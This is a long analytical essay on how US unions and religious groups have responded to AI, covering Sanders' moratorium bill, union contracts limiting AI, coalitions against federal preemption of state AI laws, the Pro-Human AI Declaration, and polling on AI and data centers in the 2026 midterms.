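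Sanders may see the difficulty of ending the ban as part of its appeal. A moratorium wouldn't remove the AI systems that hospitals and warehouses already use. Its value to a nurse is mostly as leverage, because AI companies that couldn't build would want Congress to pass a law. It would also slow AI development directly, which is one of the sponsors' stated aims. They cite predictions of mass unemployment and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

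Union leaders have been willing to stand beside Sanders without supporting his bill. In April 2026 he appeared with the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, and the heads of the autoworkers' union and both big teachers' unions. Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous," according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. Of the half-dozen or so AFL-CIO leaders there, only those from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported a slowdown. By August, positions on the moratorium looked like this:

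| Organization | Position on the federal moratorium |
|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorses the bill |
| American Association of University Professors | Endorses the bill |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Wants a slowdown; reports conflict on whether it endorses the bill |
| American Federation of Teachers (AFT) | Doesn't support it; defers to the AFL-CIO |
| AFL-CIO | Opposes it; wants union labor and fair energy costs |
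| Electricians (IBEW) and Laborers (LIUNA) | Oppose it; the IBEW has asked members to lobby Congress |

Bloomberg Law reported in June that the flight attendants' union hadn't formally endorsed the bill, but Truthout (2026) listed it as a backer in August. The union may have changed its position in between. Its president, Sara Nelson, told Bloomberg Law that the AFL-CIO's convention resolution fell short and that all the unions needed to meet in one room.

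The two sides also disagree about which jobs to count. Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, said a short burst of union construction work was a poor trade for "the decimation of many, many long-term jobs." A construction worker could answer that every construction job is temporary and that a career in the trades is a series of them. Both arguments are right about the workers they describe. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) quotes Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at Cornell's Buffalo program, as saying, "One loses, the other might gain."

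But Shakir's argument depends on the moratorium saving those long-term jobs, which is far from certain. Companies could run more AI in existing data centers or build abroad. The bill tries to prevent them from building abroad by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. That would work only as long as other countries couldn't make enough of their own.

The bill has little chance of passing for now. The House version had nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June, according to her office, and both versions expire with this Congress in early January 2027. Some organizers see the Democrats' midterm victory as a reason for labor to reconsider. A week after the election, Stephen Lerner, who led the Justice for Janitors campaigns of the 1980s and 1990s, argued that unions should join the fight against data centers immediately, in Portside's *It’s Time for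 Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). The unions he would need to persuade had formed their alliance with OpenAI six weeks earlier.

### What unions have won in contracts

Unions can limit AI without Congress if they can make employers do it. Four contracts give a sense of how much they can achieve this way.

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract it won, studios can't treat AI output as source material. Without that rule, a studio could generate a rough script with AI and hire a writer to fix it, giving the writer a smaller share of the credit and rights. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they provide was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract didn't settle whether studios could train models on old scripts, and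 the guild reserved the right to object.

SAG-AFTRA's actors struck for 118 days in the same year and won a requirement that studios get consent, with a reasonably specific description of the intended use, before making a digital replica. If an actor takes part in making the replica, the studio has to pay for the days the actor would have worked on the scenes. Studios also can't use replicas of background actors to get around the minimum number of real ones. The contract is weaker on synthetic performers, invented characters who don't copy any particular person. If a studio uses one in place of an actor, it only has to notify the union and bargain. About 22% of the members who voted rejected the contract, and many critics cited its AI terms.

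The union's video game performers struck for most of a year before ratifying their own contract in July 2025. It includes consent and disclosure rules, and it lets performers suspend consent during a strike so that companies can't use their replicas to produce new material. Without that clause, replicas could take away much of a strike's power.

The International Longshoremen's Association, whose members load and unload ships on the East and Gulf coasts, won the strictest limits on automation. It struck for three days in October 2024, settled wages, and then spent three months negotiating over automation. The six-year contract that members ratified in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, but employers can add semi-automated cranes if they also guarantee staffing. President-elect Trump publicly took the union's side in December 2024, saying that the money automation saves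 is nowhere near the harm it does to workers. His support gave employers less reason to hold out.

Dockworkers do far better in bargaining than most workers could because when they strike, ships wait offshore and stores run short within weeks. Writers and actors have less power but are still hard to replace, and they could just barely afford to strike for months. An insurance clerk has none of these advantages and most likely no union. Bargaining therefore does the most for workers who already have power.

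Unions also lobby, mainly because laws can cover everyone. The AFL-CIO is pressing state legislatures to restrict workplace surveillance and to require human oversight of health care decisions. But workers can enforce a contract through grievances and arbitration instead of waiting for a state agency, and a federal law that preempted state AI rules would ordinarily leave union contracts in place. Contracts also expire, however. The writers' and actors' 2023 contracts ran for three years, so studios could try to reopen the AI terms in 2026, when the software was much better.

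### The teachers' deal with AI companies

The AFT, with nearly 2 million members, has tried cooperating with AI companies. In July 2025 it announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center for teachers in New York City, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, said the aim was to put teachers "in the driver's seat." She also credited the example of unions that run their own training centers, such as the carpenters.

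There's a decent case for a donor-funded union course on AI. Students already use chatbots, so teachers need to understand them, and a union course may be more candid about the problems than a company's. Critics worry that the union will get used to the money and stop organizing against its donors. Trevor Griffey, a labor historian and an officer of an AFT local in California, told Truthout that the national union had put too much effort into helping teachers adapt and too little into building power in school districts. Lois Weiner, a teacher union activist, objected that leaders had decided without an informed debate among members.

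It's hard to show that the money has changed the AFT's positions. Weingarten said she declined to support the moratorium in deference to the AFL-CIO, which is plausible given how strongly the building trades feel. The union has also passed or considered language hostile to the industry, such as the resolution *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* on its website, which objects to corporations capturing the profits of AI while workers and students bear the costs. Teachers may simply expect to keep their jobs, since parents want an adult in the room and most teachers work for governments, which rarely replace whole professions quickly.

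### What they agree on

Most unions support human review of decisions about workers, limits on surveillance, notice before job cuts, and consent and pay for copied voices and faces. They want employers to bargain over new technology. They also want data centers to use union labor and pay their own energy costs. Even the moratorium's supporters would want those things if construction went ahead. These unions probably agree on these demands because none of them requires any union to give up work.

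Unions disagree over the pace of AI. Building trades gain from faster construction, while nurses lose nothing if it stops. The Teamsters want a law requiring a human "safety operator" in robotaxis and driverless trucks, which would help drivers a lot but do little for other unions' members. Their argument also depends on the claim that a person makes the vehicle safer, and Chris Urmson, who runs the driverless truck company Aurora, argues the reverse. If the crash data support Urmson, the Teamsters will have to defend the rule as a way of protecting jobs.

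Unions haven't agreed on what to ask for if AI displaces workers anyway. Shawn Fain, the autoworkers' president, wants a 32-hour week. Griffey wants unions to push for full employment or a universal income. Vishal Reddy, a negotiator for nursing home workers, told Truthout that unions should pay for polling to find out which of these ideas workers want, which suggests that nobody knows yet. A shorter week would spread the remaining work around, so it offers more than a universal income does to someone worried about losing the meaning they find in work.

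The unions' shared demands overlap heavily with what the Catholic bishops have asked for, especially on human responsibility for decisions. Fain used similar language in April, when he said workers would "not have our dignity robbed," as Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. But the AFL-CIO's convention passed resolutions supporting access to reproductive health care and the Equality Act, a bill against discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. Many bishops and nearly all conservative evangelical groups oppose both. These religious groups could still work with unions on a single bill about automated firing if they weren't asked to endorse the rest of the AFL-CIO's program.

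## Where have religious and labor groups already acted together?

Since the spring of 2025, religious groups and unions have both opposed federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI, and Congress has sided with them twice. They mostly worked separately, writing to the same politicians within days of each other. Later, it was mainly AI safety organizations that brought them together.

### The 99–1 vote

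In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate rules let budget bills pass by simple majority only if each provision affects federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to broadband grants. The move backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband program, not just the $500 million in new money.

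The AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 other labor organizations wrote to senators on June 18 to oppose preemption of state AI laws. They described nurses whose patient assignments come from secret algorithms and technology that monitors warehouse workers in bathrooms. The signers included the electricians', ironworkers' and sheet metal workers' unions, which joined OpenAI's data center alliance fifteen months later. Opposing preemption didn't threaten those unions' work, because a state law on hiring software doesn't block data center construction.

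Five days later a working group of religious leaders, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), sent its own letter. The signers included an imam at Duke University, the heads of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. One of the letter's four priorities was "Defending workers from opaque, exploitative algorithmic decision-making," which is close to what the AFL-CIO wants. Another was protecting children, which the unions hadn't mentioned. In *Faith leaders oppose federal moratorium on artificial intelligence*, the National Association of Evangelicals wrote that it was especially troubled by the threat to broadband money.

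On June 30, more than 130 organizations, led by advocates for children's online safety and responsible AI, wrote to the Senate. The signers included the American Federation of Teachers and an engineers' union, as well as the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy, a conservative Christian group. In their online letter campaign, *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab*, the Teamsters mentioned faith-based groups as partners in state legislatures but didn't name any.

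By then Cruz had agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. But the exemption didn't cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a law written to restrict AI nearly always burdens it. Advocates pressed this point, and the AFL-CIO told senators in its *Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban* that the compromise wasn't an overall improvement. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in moving to strike the whole provision. Early on July 1, 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

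The fight was closer than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck with it. By the time senators voted, the measure was certain to fail, so nobody had a reason to defend it.

Many groups claimed credit after the Senate pulled the AI regulatory ban. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told CalMatters (2025) that pressure from a wide range of groups was key, and CalMatters gave the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals as examples. In PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said that China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, among others, hated the ban. Republican voters dislike all three, so he had an obvious reason to name them.

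Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, is more credible on this point because he first proposed the ban and had little to gain from explaining its defeat. He blamed Republican hostility to Big Tech, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. The Senate's makeup supports his explanation, since Republicans held 53 seats and stripping the ban required at least four of their votes even if every Democrat was in favor. Unions have little influence over Republican senators, but Republican governors have a lot, and 17 of them opposed the ban, along with 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now*. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show *War Room* to call their senators, and told the AP that he had texted Trump advising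 him to stay neutral.

Religious conservatives also had access to Bannon. Members of the Faith Family Technology network, which Michael Toscano helps run, wrote and circulated letters from faith leaders against preemption and talked privately with the *War Room* team, Chow reports. So religious groups probably did more than the unions to win the votes in doubt.

### The defense bill and the executive order

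In November 2025, Republican lawmakers tried again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler wrote to House members on November 20 (AFL-CIO, 2025). Four days later, 43 faith leaders sent Congress a lightly edited version of the June letter. The new signers included more than a dozen rabbis and Mat Staver, founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group. Nobody signed for the Catholic bishops' conference or the Southern Baptist Convention.

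State lawmakers sent a separate letter on the same day as the faith leaders. MacKenzie announced the religious letter in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the AI safety nonprofit where he works. He also cited an Institute for Family Studies poll in which Americans opposed adding preemption to the defense bill by three to one. ARI kept a public list of preemption's opponents as well. At least this part of the campaign looks coordinated, with ARI doing much of the work. The unions seem to have run their own campaign. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

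On December 11 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. Becky Pringle, president of the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, called it dangerous (NEA (2025)). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

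Churches and unions are less useful against an order than against a bill, because there are no undecided senators to lobby. Orders are fought in court, where state attorneys general and litigators matter most. Legal pressure on a state can also work before a judge rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, with no ruling yet, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). Colorado might have weakened its law anyway, since businesses had been asking it to for two years.

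### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit best known for asking AI labs in 2023 to pause training their largest models for six months, invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes church leaders sitting next to union representatives, and progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president mixing with pro-Trump commentators. The guests included two researchers from the conservative Heritage Foundation, an analyst from the American Civil Liberties Union, *War Room*'s technology editor, and Sunny Glottmann from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the labor federation's technology policy arm. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide in 2024 after becoming romantically obsessed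 with a chatbot, also came.

The group published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4. It consists of 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of childhood and family life, personal liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. (Some reports, such as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), gave the number as 34. The version on the meeting's web page, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, lists one principle twice, which probably explains the difference.)

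Some of the principles are specific. Signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. They also want labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Other principles, such as the one that society should share AI's benefits broadly, don't commit signers to anything.

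Labor got surprisingly little from the 33 principles, none of which mentions unions, wages or collective bargaining. The closest is a demand that decisions about AI's role in transforming work have democratic support. Religion appears twice, once among the relationships AI shouldn't replace and once among the liberties it shouldn't curtail. Two principles are specifically about children, and several others would also benefit them.

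### Who signed, and who didn't

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced the declaration on FLI's behalf and named its main supporters. The labor supporters were the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The religious supporters were the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the Congress of Christian Leaders, whose president, Johnnie Moore, is the evangelical who wrote to Trump about AI in 2025. Toscano's Institute for Family Studies also signed. Walter Kim endorsed the declaration as an individual, but Hardin didn't list the evangelical association Kim leads.

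The AFL-CIO did not sign the declaration. Its Tech Institute published a separate statement on the declaration's page, supporting "the spirit of the Principles" and adding points they left out. The statement called work "an essential element of human dignity," objected to the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and listed eight policies, starting with stronger rights to organize and bargain. This looks like a polite way of joining without agreeing to the text. Press coverage also credited the Screen Writers Guild, a name that went out of use in 1954.

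Hardin named no denomination. The list didn't include the US Catholic bishops' conference, the Southern Baptist Convention, the Teamsters, the Service Employees, AFSCME, the National Education Association or the building trades. Hardin mentioned "many others," but an organization trying to show broad support would hardly leave out the Southern Baptists if they had signed.

By early December 2026 the declaration's page listed 313 organizations and 908 individual signers, a slight overcount because a few people appear more than once. The signers include rabbis, a Catholic sister who directs a media center and two local board members of SAG-AFTRA, but academics, software engineers and staff of AI safety groups are far more common.

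Some signers gave up very little. Mustafa Suleyman signed a text that would prohibit superintelligence for now, months after Microsoft announced a superintelligence team led by him. He could argue that his "humanist" version would pass the declaration's test. Moore's position is also unclear. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals dub Trump 'AI president,' call for advisory council* reports that he and his fellow evangelicals called Trump the "AI President" in their 2025 letter. Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill* reports that they also wrote that they didn't want the AI revolution to slow. The declaration's pause on superintelligence would slow it, unless Moore thinks nobody was going to build superintelligence soon.

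### Since the signing

On March 20, the White House published a plan that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." That spring, 40 organizations replied in a letter arguing that federal law should set minimum standards that states can exceed. This time the AFL-CIO itself signed, along with AFSCME, the Service Employees, the Communications Workers and the United Food and Commercial Workers. The religious signers were the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which organizes religious investors, and a media ministry of the United Church of Christ, a liberal Protestant denomination. ARI was on the original list, and FLI added its name by May 7, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

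The worker letter and the declaration are the clearest cases of churches and unions acting together. The worker letter attracted liberal Protestants and religious investors, who have worked with unions for decades. The declaration attracted evangelicals, who rarely work with unions, but no large unions outside teaching and acting. Evangelicals and the Service Employees have not yet jointly backed a demand about workers.

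Religious leaders have also kept acting without unions. In April, 20 of them wrote to Congress that the decision to kill "must never be delegated to a machine," Axios (2026) reported. Unions could easily have supported the letter, but they don't usually work on that issue.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for regular audits of the leading labs. Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, some within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Congress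 went into the midterms without passing preemption, which opponents have now resisted successfully for a year and a half.

### What labor has done with the encyclical

Soon after Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, the North Shore AFL-CIO, a regional federation in northeast Ohio, produced a guide that sets quotations from the encyclical beside the national federation's AI principles. *Unions and Magnifica Humanitas* (Pearson, 2026) pairs the AFL-CIO's demand for human review of automated decisions with Leo's view that decisions should be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight." A bishop and a union president could both defend that position before a legislative committee. Leo also wants employers who introduce AI to take "verifiable measures to protect the employment, retraining and participation of workers," which goes a bit beyond the advance notice and retraining that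 unions usually settle for.

Pearson also quotes some criticism. Leo asks unions to be open to new kinds of employment and to represent the people in them, which Pearson takes as a reason to organize gig workers and contractors. But the guide covers only the parallels between the two documents. The federation's own AI event this year was a partnership with two universities, and Pearson mentions no diocese. So far the guide is a union publication about a papal letter, written without the Church's involvement, though a Catholic union member in Cleveland could use it to persuade a priest.

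### Who pays for the joint work

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pays for most of this joint work. It has more than 35 full-time staff. Its money comes largely from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it other cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. FLI hosted the New Orleans meeting, drafted the declaration's preamble and announced the result. It employs Brian Boyd, a moral theologian, as its liaison to American religious groups, and hosts a separate letter for Christian leaders, *Christianity in the Age of AI*. Its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, has a budget of up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

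ARI does something similar on a smaller scale. It published the faith leaders' letter, signed the worker letter and sent its head of policy to New Orleans. MacKenzie told Chow that religious leaders' outspokenness had helped ARI's work. The Faith Family Technology network depends less on the safety groups because Toscano's institute has its own staff, but it mostly connects religious conservatives to each other and to Republicans.

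Churches and unions are connected mainly through organizations whose chief concern is catastrophic risk. If the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lost interest, the declaration would probably soon stop mattering. Still, it seems unfair to call the effort astroturf, meaning a campaign that wealthy backers present as a popular movement, because the AFL-CIO and the evangelical association were both fighting preemption months before the New Orleans meeting. But FLI chose the guests for that meeting, which may be why the declaration has a principle on self-replicating AI and none on collective bargaining.

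FLI also works with politicians whom unions oppose. Five days after the declaration, FLI announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on training crisis counselors and collecting reports of harm from chatbots. In 2023, DeSantis signed a law that makes it harder for most of the state's public-sector unions to collect dues and keep their certification. Unions can tolerate this work while FLI is only a host, but tolerating it would be much harder if they shared a budget with FLI.

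### Separate offers

Religious and labor groups already form a loose coalition against federal preemption of state AI laws. They share one demand, that states stay free to regulate, and some of them sign the same letters. There's little sign of joint organization, such as a common budget, a shared lobbying team or a bill they wrote together. Cooperation is also easier because they don't have to agree on what should replace a law to stop it. Unions could oppose preemption to protect rules on workplace surveillance, while evangelicals could oppose it to protect rules on chatbots for children.

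Opponents can exploit that difference by exempting the laws one side cares about from federal preemption. Cruz and Blackburn tried this in 2025 with laws protecting children and musicians. Children's groups rejected the offer because they thought the exemption was worthless, not out of loyalty to nurses or warehouse workers. Trump's executive order takes the same approach, asking for a preemption law that would exempt child safety rules but not workplace rules. Religious groups would find a carefully drafted exemption much harder to reject.

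Obernolte and Trahan's newer bill, the FRONTIER Act, could test the coalition in a different way. As introduced, it would leave alone state protections for minors and state rules for businesses that use AI, which cover most of what churches and unions want. It would override new state rules requiring developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents, which FLI and ARI care about most. Trahan now wants to let stronger state laws stand, and Democrats will control the House from January. If she fails, churches and unions will have to decide whether to fight for the laws the safety groups want when the state laws they care about most are no longer at risk.

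## How strong is public opposition, and does it move votes?

Churches and unions have helped keep Congress from preempting state AI laws, but neither has shown that it can make a politician lose an election over AI. Most of the public shares their worries, but very few people vote based on them. Data centers came closest to being an exception in 2026, but many voters disliked them for reasons that had little to do with AI.

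### What people tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults online and by phone from September 24 to 28, 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. NORC recruits its panel at random, which is more reliable than surveying volunteers, and the margin of error was 2.9 points.

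About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. This is encouraging for a religious and labor coalition, because those are roughly the two demands its members share. But most people also rated economic growth highly, and about half did so for innovation. They rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose which one they would give up.

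In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of respondents wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The result is more believable because the survey's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and had no obvious reason to want that answer.

Pew Research Center surveys ask whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The share who feel more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, but nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Concern then stayed level through 2025. The politics changed later than public concern did, when people found something specific to oppose.

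Some of the people behind these numbers have several worries at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI goes (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Either a union organizer or someone who works on catastrophic risk could plausibly recruit him.

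Neither party has won these people over. Only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but when Labow's colleagues asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose Democrats, 21% chose Republicans and 39% trusted neither.

AP-NORC's summary gives results by party but not by religion or union membership, and no other pollster seems to have published opinions on the pace of AI by those groups. This would be hard to do well with an ordinary sample. Fox News (2026) did report white evangelicals and union households separately in its September poll, but the margins of error were 6 and 7.5 points, so the groups would have to differ by about 10 points for anyone to be confident the gap was real. They clearly differ on the president, with 64% of white evangelicals and 36% of union households approving of him. Party is the best available guide, and it suggests that white evangelicals are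 closer to Republicans, 54% of whom think AI is moving too fast, than to Democrats, 76% of whom do. A bare majority of evangelicals may therefore agree with their own leaders on this, which is less than the national figure implies.

### Wording and sponsors

Small changes in a poll question can greatly change how much opposition to data centers it finds. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centers nationally, 52% opposed them in their state and 65% opposed them in their own town, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), an analysis of the year's polls and local votes. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes another poll in which half of adults supported building more data centers in the US, but support fell when the question tied the plan to Trump.

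Opinion also moved quickly. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public evenly split on data centers, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By March 2026, 71% opposed building them locally in a Gallup poll that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites. Some of that jump probably comes from Gallup asking about local construction, but Brookings also describes a shift from cautious optimism to outright opposition. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that in June few people said they knew much about data centers. Opinions formed this quickly and on so little information could presumably change again.

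Sponsors tend to publish polls that help them, and they can get those results honestly by choosing what to ask. Polls on which party voters prefer are an example. In September a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling AI (Rothschild (2026), *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later AP-NORC found the parties about even. After the election the advocacy group Climate Power announced that battleground voters preferred Democrats by 21 points on data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Voters dislike data centers much more than AI in general.

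Pollsters can also inflate agreement by asking about something few people would oppose. In a survey for the Rainey Center, 81% of voters called it at least important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have clear plans to regulate AI and protect jobs (Harbath, *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*). Voters would probably say much the same about clear plans on many other issues. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reports that midterm voters preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by double digits, but Navigator is a progressive pollster and chose both positions.

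Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wants strict AI rules, launched an organization in September. Its poll of 1,502 registered voters found that half thought AI was moving too fast, but respondents ranked AI last of 13 issues (Gold (2026), *The public wants a say in AI development*). The low ranking is more convincing because it weakens the sponsor's case.

### How much AI weighs in a vote

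Estimates of AI's salience in the midterms range from under 1% of voters to over half, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. The figures in the table come from three sources. Lundry collected the exit polls and an OpenAI-funded survey by TrueDot.ai. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported two October polls. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

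| What the pollster asked | Share naming AI or data centers |
|---|---|
| Most important issue for your vote, in your own words (NYT/Siena) | under 0.5% |
| What drove your vote (Cygnal) | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the country (Reuters/Ipsos) | 3% |
| Most important issue in your vote (TrueDot) | 3% |
| Did data centers influence your vote at all? If so, how much? (TrueDot) | 33% |
| How much did data centers influence your vote? "A lot" or "some" (TrueDot) | 57% |
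| Crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress (NBC exit poll) | 56% |

The 33% and the 57% come from the same TrueDot survey, which gave each version of the question to a random half of its sample. The share of people who reported that data centers had influenced them was 24 points lower when interviewers first offered the chance to say that data centers hadn't mattered. OpenAI has an interest in the lower number, but random assignment makes the gap hard to dismiss.

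The NBC question has a similar problem. While 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, more said the same of corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). The average voter gave that much weight to nearly four of the five issues, and someone with four major reasons for a choice would usually make the same one with only three.

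Still, AI matters more to the public than it did. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people online in January 2026 and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the previous year. Gizmodo's later article on the firm's polling, *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, was much more dramatic, reporting that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Both could be accurate, because guns and abortion usually rank low in polls of the general public.

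Guns and abortion are also the best argument against relying on these rankings. Hashim and colleagues point out that neither has been a top-five issue for most voters, yet each has enough single-issue voters to swing elections. A similar bloc might form around AI, but the gun and abortion movements spent decades organizing their voters, often through clubs and churches, and so far nobody has done this for AI.

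### From 64% to a handful of switchers

This illustrative example uses 1,000 voters in one race. If they resemble the adults AP-NORC surveyed, 640 of them think AI is moving too fast. Suppose AI weighs heavily for 3% of voters, the Reuters/Ipsos figure, and all of them want it slowed. I also guess that four in five of those voters would have voted for the candidate who is stricter on AI anyway, and that only half face a race in which the candidates clearly differ on it. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with the 23% who called AI and data centers "crucial" in NBC's exit poll.

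| Voters out of 1,000 | AI weighs heavily for 3% | AI weighs heavily for 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI is moving too fast | 640 | 640 |
| And AI weighs heavily in their vote | 30 | 230 |
| And would otherwise pick the candidate who is softer on AI | 6 | 46 |
| And the candidates clearly differ on AI | 3 | 23 |
| Change in the margin | 0.6 points | 4.6 points |

(A voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by twice the share who switch.)

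Three voters in a thousand can decide only a very close race. Twenty-three in a thousand could have come close to deciding the Ohio Senate election, which the Democrat Sherrod Brown won by about five points. The true numbers are probably much closer to those in the left-hand column, because so many of the people who call AI crucial also call other issues crucial. The example also leaves out voters who would switch in the opposite direction, such as those who worry most about losing to China.

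The coalition could matter most at the step from 30 voters to 6. Worried Democrats mostly vote for Democrats already, so the voters who could change a result are Republicans who would leave their party over AI. White evangelicals very rarely leave the Republican Party. Unions have somewhat better prospects, since many of their members are less attached to either party. Religious conservatives may be more successful in primaries.

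### Forty of forty-one

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40 of them, according to the election site Ballotpedia. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them, so the headlines, which often said that 40 measures passed, were not quite right. Lundry, counting more broadly, finds that the side favoring restrictions won 46 of 47 measures and 73% of about 260,000 votes.

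That side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. About three-quarters of the 430 people who voted there turned down a rule that would have made large industrial projects go through an outside review and a public hearing before the town could approve them. The rule did not mention data centers. The side favoring restrictions averaged 51% on measures that set up a procedure without naming data centers, compared with 81% on measures that asked directly whether people wanted data centers there.

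This is a problem for churches and unions because much of what they want is procedural, such as human review of firings, appeal rights and outside audits. Voters get much less excited about procedures than about stopping a building. A ballot campaign for a human review law would need to make people picture a particular worker or patient.

These landslides also come from a small and unusual set of places. The 260,000 votes were well under 1% of national turnout, and most came from towns where someone disliked a project enough to get it on the ballot. National surveys show that opposition is widespread, though. In the exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. NBC and CBS both published the 76% figure and the Associated Press reported about three-quarters, but all three may be reporting the same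 poll. In 2025 a single firm, SSRS, ran one poll for all three, according to CBS News. If they kept that arrangement, their agreement adds no evidence.

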